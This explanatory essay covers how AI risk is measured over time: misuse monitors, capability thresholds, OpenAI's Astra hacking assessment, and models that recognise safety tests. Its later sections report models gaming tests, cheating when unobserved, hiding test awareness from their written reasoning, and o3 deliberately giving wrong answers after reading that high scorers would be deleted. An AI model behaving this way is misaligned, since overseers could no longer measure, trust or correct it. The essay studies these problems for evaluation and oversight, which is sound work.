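A monitor can tolerate many more false alarms if an alarm leads only to a closer look. In Anthropic's system, when the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, a larger classifier based on the model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged and refused 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have made the product unpleasant to use, but escalating them took only some computing time.

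Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a formula for that cost:

total cost = cost of the probe + share escalated × cost of the classifier

Suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and the classifier uses 25%, two of the illustrative figures in their article. Running the probe on all traffic and escalating 5.5% of it to the classifier then adds about 1.5% to compute, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the real system adds about 1%, down from 23.7% for its predecessor.

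By the same formula, the EMA with a 13.55% false-alarm rate would cost about 3.5%, so it could still be a useful first stage. However, long inputs take longer to re-read, so one false alarm on a 900,000-token input uses roughly as much of the second classifier's time as 900 false alarms on 1,000-token inputs.

The second classifier can make mistakes on long inputs too. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that leading models used as classifiers missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short harmful requests and 55.41% of long ones, although the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long ones. An operator could send the classifier only the passage that triggered the alarm, but this could remove context that would have explained the alarm.

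Google DeepMind's researchers studied a design with two thresholds. The probe accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The two classifiers make partly different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. But neither design can catch a harmful request that the probe has confidently cleared, which is a reason to set the threshold for escalation low and accept more escalations.

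### From tokens to accounts

Some misuse does not show up in any ten tokens, or even in a single conversation. OpenAI describes the same problem with agents, whose steps can each look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Detecting such misuse requires readings over longer units, such as a turn in a conversation, a user's account or a month of use.

The ceiling on an average, familiar from the chatbot's weekly counts, matters more here than it does for tokens. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives the example of a conversation in which every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. The average remains at 0.5 whether there are two such turns or 20. Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it:

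score = highest turn + 0.45 × share of turns that look suspicious + bonuses

The bonuses are for signs such as several kinds of suspicious wording or scores that keep rising. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95 and trigger the alarm, while a single turn at 0.3 among four scores only 0.41. On a test set, the formula caught 534 of 588 harmful conversations and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones. Corll had built nearly all the harmful conversations from suspicious phrases, so the results may not carry over to real users. The formula also includes an average, the share of suspicious turns. Harmless opening turns had diluted this average in 15 of the 54 conversations it missed. In two other collections, the harmful conversations used innocent wording, and the formula caught none of them because the individual turns gave it no signal to add up.

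*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two kinds of memory for judging whole accounts. One keeps a user's most recent prompts, up to 100, and the other keeps the 30 prompts with the highest harm scores, however old they are. A language model then reads the stored prompts together and judges the user. If 20 of a user's 400 prompts are harmful and evenly spread, the last 100 contain about five of them, while the other memory could hold all 20. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a harmful case ranks above a harmless one, where random guessing would score 0.5. Compared with judging inputs separately, keeping the highest-scoring prompts raised this from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small one.

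Keeping the highest scores solves the dilution problem but penalises heavy users, who produce more high scores by chance. At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries a month has a 39% chance of at least one flag, if every flag is a mistake and the mistakes are independent. Suspending accounts after one flag would therefore be unreasonable, while requiring three in a month would affect about 1.4% of these users. The limit should also rise with the number of queries, for instance through a CUSUM whose allowance is the number of false flags expected from that much use.

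In practice the mistakes would be correlated. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist who asks about pathogens every day could collect three false flags in a week, and a longer window would add more. An account-level gate needs either a baseline for that kind of work or a person to read the flagged conversations before anyone suspends the account. It also has to link a user's sessions, so the company must store more about its customers than a token-level monitor requires.

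## Capability thresholds that require a sustained level

Capability thresholds rely on far fewer measurements than live monitors do, and most depend only on whether a model can do a certain thing. A few also require a certain level to be sustained, which builds something like a time average into the definition.

### OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

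For self-improvement, either of two signs is enough to make a model Critical:

- **Leading indicator:** the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- **Lagging indicator:** the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

The leading indicator is an ability that could accelerate research, and the lagging indicator is the acceleration itself. The framework gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

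The Critical levels for weapons and hacking have no duration requirement. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, even if it has done so for only a day. The difference makes sense because one successful attack can be a catastrophe, while the stated danger of self-improvement is that new risks keep appearing faster than OpenAI can find and reduce them, which a single fast month would not cause.

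This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcements still linked to the 2025 version, and its November assessment of GPT-6.2 used the same High and Critical levels.

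Alongside the older document, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework's highest tier for loss of control includes models that can work alone for "extended, sustained periods of time". That phrase describes how long a model can keep working, so a model could meet it in its first long test, without any record of earlier results.

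### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the levels for AI research cover models that could accelerate it "to potentially destabilizing levels". Their summary does not require the acceleration to have lasted, or even to have begun. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews the safety case before an external launch. For advanced research abilities, it also does so before large-scale internal use.

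In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds meant to reveal less extreme risks sooner. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Both steps give the company more time to react without requiring anyone to measure a speed-up.

Anthropic has used a twofold acceleration of research as its threshold, while OpenAI uses a fivefold one, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026. How cautious a threshold is also depends on how long the acceleration must last, because the progress that can accumulate before a halt is the multiple times the required duration. The table shows that progress in months of research at the ordinary speed.

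| Speed of research | Lasting 3 months | Lasting 6 months | Lasting 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fivefold | 15 | 30 | 60 |

A twofold threshold with a one-year requirement would therefore allow more progress than a fivefold threshold with a three-month requirement.

"Several months" at a given level is awkward to define when tests happen at irregular intervals. OpenAI's tests are irregular because the company ties them to events instead of dates. It tests every major model before release, and other updates if they bring an unexpected jump in ability. It can also choose an unfinished version for testing if it forecasts a severe risk during development. Flynn and colleagues mention early-warning evaluations but don't specify an interval between them.

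### Whether the lagging indicator comes too late

The essay's main objection is that OpenAI's lagging indicator would trigger a halt too late. It interprets "several months" as six, assumes that research jumps straight from normal speed to five times that speed, and concludes that roughly three years of progress would accumulate before the halt. Six months at five times normal speed is 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. At four weeks per generation, those six months would contain about six and a half steps as large as the one from o1 to o3.

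The rounding barely affects the argument, since the assumptions are generous to OpenAI. If the speed doubled again halfway through the six months, 45 months of progress would accumulate. A gradual speed-up would add progress before the six months began. For example, if speed rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, that year would bring three years of progress.

OpenAI could reply that the lagging indicator is only a backstop. A model that makes research five times faster would probably already be a superhuman researcher, and would then have met the leading indicator months earlier. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, and work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. So the delay in the lagging indicator matters mainly if nobody notices when a model first becomes a superhuman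 researcher.

The essay argues that nobody could identify the leading indicator, because the framework names no test or method for doing so. It also argues that the indicator would come too late, since a model that already does research better than the best humans leaves little time to prepare. Even a perfect test would therefore answer only the first objection.

### Whether anyone can measure it

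The lagging indicator is also hard to measure, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one generation with another, or said how many months "several" means.

The essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast the methods of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, become more efficient. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three, even though this is one of the better-measured trends. Many recent gains came from later stages of training, which are harder to measure. The essay therefore suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be hidden within the measurement error.

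That may be slightly too strong. If someone had one such estimate for 2024 and another for today, with independent errors of this size, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true speed-up of anywhere from 2.2 to 11 times. That range excludes normal progress but hardly distinguishes OpenAI's threshold from Anthropic's. However, Epoch's estimate uses years of results, and an estimate from a few months of data would be less certain.

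As a replacement, the essay proposes a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. By its estimate, this would leave about two years if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.5 months. A fixed level is easier to check than a change of speed, but the result can still depend heavily on how the tester counts runs in which the model cheated, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the opening section, show. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. At the essay's rate of growth, a horizon of 11.3 hours would reach that level in about 17 months, 71 hours in about eight, and 270 hours in just over one.

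The essay also calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At present, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The essay notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 report. METR has since assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes outside tests of biology and hacking, but OpenAI ran all five self-improvement tests itself. Those tests measure performance on research tasks, such as finding bugs in failed experiments, and don't measure the time between model generations.

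The essay also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. Because OpenAI makes that judgement itself, this complaint is also partly about who decides.

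### The case for requiring duration

A rate of progress is much noisier than a level, because measuring it means subtracting one uncertain reading from another. Suppose time horizons normally double every 3.5 months, and each estimate has a standard error of a factor of 1.5. If a developer compares two readings taken a month apart, there is about an 8% chance that noise alone will make normal progress look at least five times as fast as it is. A developer that made this comparison every month would get about one false alarm a year. With readings two months apart, the chance falls to 0.3%.

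Noise of this size would therefore justify a requirement of two or three months, but not six. A longer requirement helps filter out one-off jumps. If a new training method quadruples the time horizon in one month, research seems to have run at seven times its normal speed that month. If the next five months are normal, the average speed over all six is only twice the usual one. Halting development over such a jump would be a mistake if the concern is continuing acceleration, although the new model's existing capabilities might still be dangerous.

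Requiring a sustained level would be a poor fit for a threshold based on ability. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools or instructions may reveal more later. A model that builds a working attack one day and fails the next has still shown that it can build one, so averaging the two results would understate the danger. A model may also underperform on purpose, which lowers the average too. A high score can also be wrong, for instance if the model has memorised the answers, but the remedy is a new test.

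### How far an average falls behind exponential growth

Averaging has a further cost when ability grows exponentially, because older readings are then much lower than the current level. If the level doubles every *d* months, and readings arrive continuously over a window of *T* months, then:

average / current level = (1 − 2^(−*T*/*d*)) / ((*T*/*d*) × ln 2)

The delay is the time since the current level was equal to today's average:

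delay = *d* × log₂(current level / average)

If the level doubles every 3.5 months, its six-month average is about 58% of the current level and 2.7 months behind it. The table compares this with research that is five times as fast, where the level would double every three weeks.

| Window | Doubling every 3.5 months: average as share of current level | Delay | Doubling every 3 weeks: average as share of current level | Delay |
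|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 0.5 months | 63% | 0.5 months |
| 3 months | 75% | 1.4 months | 32% | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 58% | 2.7 months | 17% | 1.8 months |
| 12 months | 38% | 4.9 months | 8% | 2.5 months |

Faster growth shortens the average's delay in months, but the model changes more during that delay. With a six-month window and growth five times as fast, the average is 1.8 months behind, and the level grows almost sixfold in that time.

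A developer could compensate for the delay that averaging causes by lowering the threshold to 58% of the level it cares about. This works only while the doubling time remains 3.5 months. If progress accelerates, which is what a self-improvement threshold is meant to detect, the lowered threshold will be too high.

### Fitting a trend instead

Fitting a trend removes much of the delay. The developer takes the logarithm of each reading from the last six months, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The developer then fits a line to these values and uses its end point to estimate today's level. If growth has been steady, this estimate has no systematic delay.

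The trend's end point is noisier than an average. With six monthly readings, its standard error is 0.72 times that of a single reading, compared with 0.41 for a plain average of the logarithms. The trend therefore reduces noise less than half as much as averaging does, but this is probably worthwhile when the alternative is an estimate almost three months out of date.

The method assumes steady growth within the window. Suppose the level doubles every 3.5 months until the fourth of six monthly readings, then grows five times as fast. At the sixth reading, the fitted line is at 64% of the true level and a plain average of the six readings is at 30%. The line's slope implies that research is running at about 2.5 times its normal speed, when it is actually running at five times. A shorter window would reflect the change sooner but be noisier.

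Requiring a sustained level also works only if the readings measure the same thing, and AI tests change often. OpenAI replaced its self-improvement tests when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol because models were close to the maximum score on one and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under test conditions. For Astra, it retired two hacking tests and a third set of tasks. When a test can no longer distinguish between good models, the trend flattens even though ability continues to grow. Joining an old series to a new one requires running at least one model on both tests.

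### A legal threshold based on six-month averages

The European Union's Digital Services Act already uses a six-month average in a legal threshold. It imposes extra duties, including risk assessments and audits, on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Companies must publish their average monthly users over the past six months at least once every six months. The extra duties end only after the average has stayed below 45 million for an uninterrupted year.

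Suppose a service's users double every six months. When its six-month average reaches 45 million, it already has about 62 million users, and it passed 45 million nearly three months earlier. If the average reaches 45 million just after a publication date, the public may not learn of it for almost another six months.

A delay like this is tolerable for a rule about size, because a service with 45 million users is hardly more dangerous than one with 44 million, and averaging stops a single viral month from changing a company's legal duties. The delay is harder to tolerate when a model suddenly becomes able to break into well-protected systems, because the danger rises sharply at once.

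### Astra and the Critical level for hacking

In August 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra did unusually well in a few days of internal tests. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The restrictions began at that point, although OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and required monitoring whenever it used tools. It also paused internal work with the model that did not meet the stricter security requirements, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and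 there was also a wider pause in training.

OpenAI spent the following weeks collecting different evidence instead of repeating the first tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score was suspect because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

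Experts at OpenAI also gave Astra real targets and let it work without advice. It broke out of a well-protected browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account, which took 12 hours.

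OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, 25 days after the first announcement. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical label therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own tests, though a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its product.

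Waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls for those 25 days. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Doing so mistakenly here would have delayed one model by some weeks. The restrictions were also milder than the framework's wording suggests. The table of thresholds calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, but the company paused only some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. By 1 September it considered its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released Astra two days later.

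The same rule would make the lagging indicator for self-improvement far more sensitive. Given the margin of error calculated above from Epoch's figures, OpenAI could not rule out a fivefold speed-up once it had measured a speed-up of about 2.2 times. OpenAI has not said whether it would apply the rule this way, or whether the several months would have to pass first.

An average across models would have hidden the change in Astra. On a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one, for an average of 25%, which is far from either model's success rate. Requiring Astra's hacking ability to last six months would have made even less sense, because those six months would have ended in February 2027, long after the model's release.

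Self-improvement ratings are changing almost as quickly. In September, Astra was rated below even the High level. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High, making it the first model at that level that the company has released to the public. The two ratings are only 75 days apart, so at this pace a six-month record of self-improvement would have to combine results from several models.

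## Gaming that lasts as long as the measurement

Averaging makes gaming harder only if the gamer has to repeat the manipulation for every reading, as with a false currency trade. Sustained manipulation takes little or no effort to keep up, so a longer window doesn't protect against it. In AI, the main concern of this kind is a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

### The case for a long record

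*In Search of Lost Time* (Joudaki, 2025) argues that people should judge an AI system's loyalty by a long record of its behaviour. Joudaki worries less about a rebellious machine than about one that earns more when its users are anxious, lonely and unable to stop checking it. A persuasive system can please an evaluator for an hour, but Joudaki writes that time "makes sustained performance expensive". Over months, there will be times when honesty puts the system at a disadvantage or a user is easy to exploit, and a system that only pretends to be loyal has to keep pretending through all of them.

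Joudaki compares this with Takens' theorem, a result about systems that change over time. If a system follows a smooth, fixed rule and its state has *d* dimensions, then 2*d* + 1 successive readings of almost any single quantity are enough to tell its states apart. For a system with three dimensions, seven readings are enough. Joudaki admits that these assumptions are too idealized for AI. The word "almost" is a particular problem, because a deceptive system would try to show evaluators one of the exceptions.

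The practical proposal is to keep a dated record of what users asked, what the system advised, what the users did next and how things turned out. Developers would train a system on the record up to some date, test it on what came afterwards, and repeat for many dates. Joudaki concedes that "a perfect actor might keep acting", but argues that a long record is still harder to fake than a snapshot, and that a motive which stays hidden forever makes no practical difference.

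That reply is convincing if the record covers everything the system does. A chatbot that never exploits lonely users does them no harm, whatever its motives, just as a bank that reports the daily average of its assets has to hold fewer assets throughout the period to report a lower figure. The reply fails if the system can tell which moments will enter the record, or if the record contains no occasion on which the system would have gained by misbehaving. Unlike a human impostor, a model also doesn't get tired of keeping up the act. It has to read the whole prompt anyway, so noticing that the prompt looks like a test takes almost no extra effort, even the thousandth time.

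### Errors that every reading shares

The chatbot from the opening section receives 1,000 harmful test requests a week and has a threshold of 20. If it would fulfil 5% of such requests from real users, but recognises 98% of the test requests and refuses all of those, it fulfils about one test request a week (1,000 × 2% × 5%) instead of 50. After 12 weeks, the company would have counted about 12 failures in 12,000 requests, a rate of 0.1% with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.17%. Another year of testing would narrow the interval around 0.1%, while the rate for real users would still be 5%.

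For a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true rate

An evaluator who knew what share of tests the model recognises could calculate the true rate, but a small error in that share can change the result a lot. A measured rate of 0.1% implies a true rate of 5% if the model recognises 98% of tests and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is.

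In milder cases, readings share only part of their error, for example because they use the same questions or the same automatic grader. If any two readings have correlation *r*, the average of *n* readings is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Number of readings | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 | Worth, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
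| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Suppose each test score has independent noise of 1.4 points, as in the Qwen set-up described earlier, plus a shared error of about 0.9 points, which makes *r* about 0.3. Averaging 12 scores gives a standard error of about 1 point, and averaging more cannot bring it below about 0.9.

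The formula assumes that readings a year apart are as closely correlated as readings a day apart. If the correlation is instead 0.3 between neighbouring weeks and fades with distance (0.09 for two weeks apart, 0.027 for three), 52 weekly readings are worth about 28 independent ones. A longer window therefore reduces the error caused by an overloaded server that recovers after a few days. It does not reduce the error caused by a flawed set of questions, for which the evaluator needs a different test. With *r* at 0.3, adding a second test whose errors are unrelated to the first would double the ceiling from 3.3 independent readings to 6.7.

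### How often models recognise tests

Current models often recognise tests, though the measured rate depends on how researchers check for recognition. Williams and colleagues report that when researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or real use, it correctly classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of six groups of ordinary tests as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

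A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Some of that gap may be harmless, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about it otherwise. But *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an examination of the internal activity of Mythos, another Anthropic model, found that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

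Anthropic now looks for this internal activity in its audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, according to the system card quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Three earlier models reached it in 32% (Opus 5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 36% (Opus 5.5).

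Other companies' models show the same tendency. In tests by Apollo Research, Meta's Muse Spark mentioned that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had seen, and it named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

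The developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for misbehaviour. A summary by AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), says OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

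### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway would not bias an average. For that reason, cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that the system card includes almost nothing about whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a hypothetical audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and awareness affected a choice in 43%. If awareness suppressed misbehaviour in all of that 43%, the rate without it would be 45%. If awareness instead caused all the misbehaviour in the audit, the rate without it would be zero.

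*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, an average over recognisable tests could understate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

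Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning or restriction and must decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. The effect of knowing the purpose may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test measured.

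Models can also become more careless when they believe a situation is unreal. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real-world consequences. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model will look too safe when it recognises a test. On tests of dangerous abilities, the concern is that a model will deliberately score low. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. o3 worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones.

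OpenAI's study *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) suggests where this behaviour comes from. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will score or supervise an action, instead of about the situation itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 from a stage of training that rewarded ability, before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests.

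Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible programming task, the share of runs with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model in the second task had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the test, and a time average would look equally good in both cases.

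Schoen and Nitishinskaya also point out that a model which behaves well because it expects monitoring may behave badly when it thinks it is unmonitored. Training against metagaming could make this worse by teaching models to hide their metagaming. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing information about specific tests and oversight methods from training text. That could make tests harder to recognise, but Cam's case rests mostly on conceptual arguments, and experiments are still under way.

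### Inspections without a timetable

When a developer rather than a model does the gaming, an inspector can respond by visiting on unpredictable dates. Suppose a company gains £10,000 a day from relaxing its safety filters, and an inspector visits every 30 days and always notices if the filters are relaxed that day. If the company knows the date, it can relax them for 29 days and restore them on the 30th, and no fine will deter it because it is never caught. If the inspector instead has a one-in-30 chance of visiting on any given day, each day of relaxed filters carries an expected fine of one-thirtieth of the full amount, so a fine above £300,000 makes cheating unprofitable.

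The chance of a visit has to stay constant from day to day. An inspector who visits on one random day in each calendar month makes the same number of visits, but a company visited on the 5th knows it won't be visited again before the 1st of the next month.

Inspections also inform the inspector, and a regular schedule does this better. With a visit every 30 days, the latest reading is 15 days old on average. With random visits at the same average rate, it is about 30 days old on average, and nearly one gap in 20 lasts more than 90 days. Economic theory therefore favours periodic review when the main problem is the inspector's lack of information, as with a server fault that nobody is hiding, and random inspection when the main problem is the incentive to cheat. A regulator facing both problems could keep a regular schedule and add surprise visits.

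Random timing alone does little about a model that recognises tests, because the model can still recognise an unannounced test if it looks like an exam. To surprise the model as well as the developer, the check has to look like ordinary work, and the simplest way to achieve this is to sample ordinary work at random. An auditor might, for example, examine one in every thousand live conversations, chosen after they have ended, so that neither the company nor the model could know in advance which ones would count.

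O'Brien recommends more monitoring after release for this reason, but cites a report by the US standards agency NIST, which found that experts broadly agree on the need for such monitoring but that validated methods are still scarce. Live monitoring also comes too late for a release decision, because people are already using the model.

### Real conversations before release

OpenAI's simulated deployment is meant to provide evidence of this quality before release. A new model answers real messages that users sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues used automatic graders to check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed.

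GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish these simulations from real use. The three measures were whether the model classified a conversation as a test when asked, whether its reasoning mentioned an alignment test unprompted, and whether its reasoning contained metagaming.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
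| Mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row matters most for the earlier formula. If a model behaved perfectly in every conversation it took for a test, ordinary tests would reveal at most 1.1% of its real misbehaviour rate, while the simulation would reveal about 95%. (The 5% of real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.)

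The simulation was also good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Predictions based on difficult prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct in 7 of the same 13 (54%). For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was more accurate than the simulation in 9 of 20 categories, and the simulation's overall error was no smaller. But assuming no change is useless for a gate, whose purpose is to catch changes. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

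Agents are harder to simulate because they open files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulating model received the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

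Outsiders rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data. An independent auditor could therefore run a rougher version of the same check, at least for ordinary chat.

The method depends on graders that often need to read a model's reasoning to recognise deception, so it would become less reliable if models stopped writing down their intentions. Old conversations may also not prompt a new model to use abilities that its predecessor lacked. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

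### Counting rare events

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 conversations, independently each time. The chance that 3,000 conversations include at least one case is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. But these cases hardly change the average score, because the other conversations are harmless. A gate based only on the average would miss behaviour that almost certainly appeared in its own data, so it has to count such events separately.

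The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from a clean record. After *n* conversations without a case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 conversations give a limit of about 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 80% of the conversations as tests and hides the behaviour in them, the evaluator needs 15,000 conversations to reach the same limit, or 300,000 if the model recognises 99%. A week of real use can easily provide that many conversations that don't look like tests, which is a better reason for collecting data over time than the averaging itself.

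Counting works only if somebody checks what the grader flags. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, then 3,000 conversations will contain about three false flags as well as three real ones. Even with no real cases, the grader would flag six or more conversations 8% of the time. Somebody can find out which flags are real by reading the six transcripts, which takes an hour.

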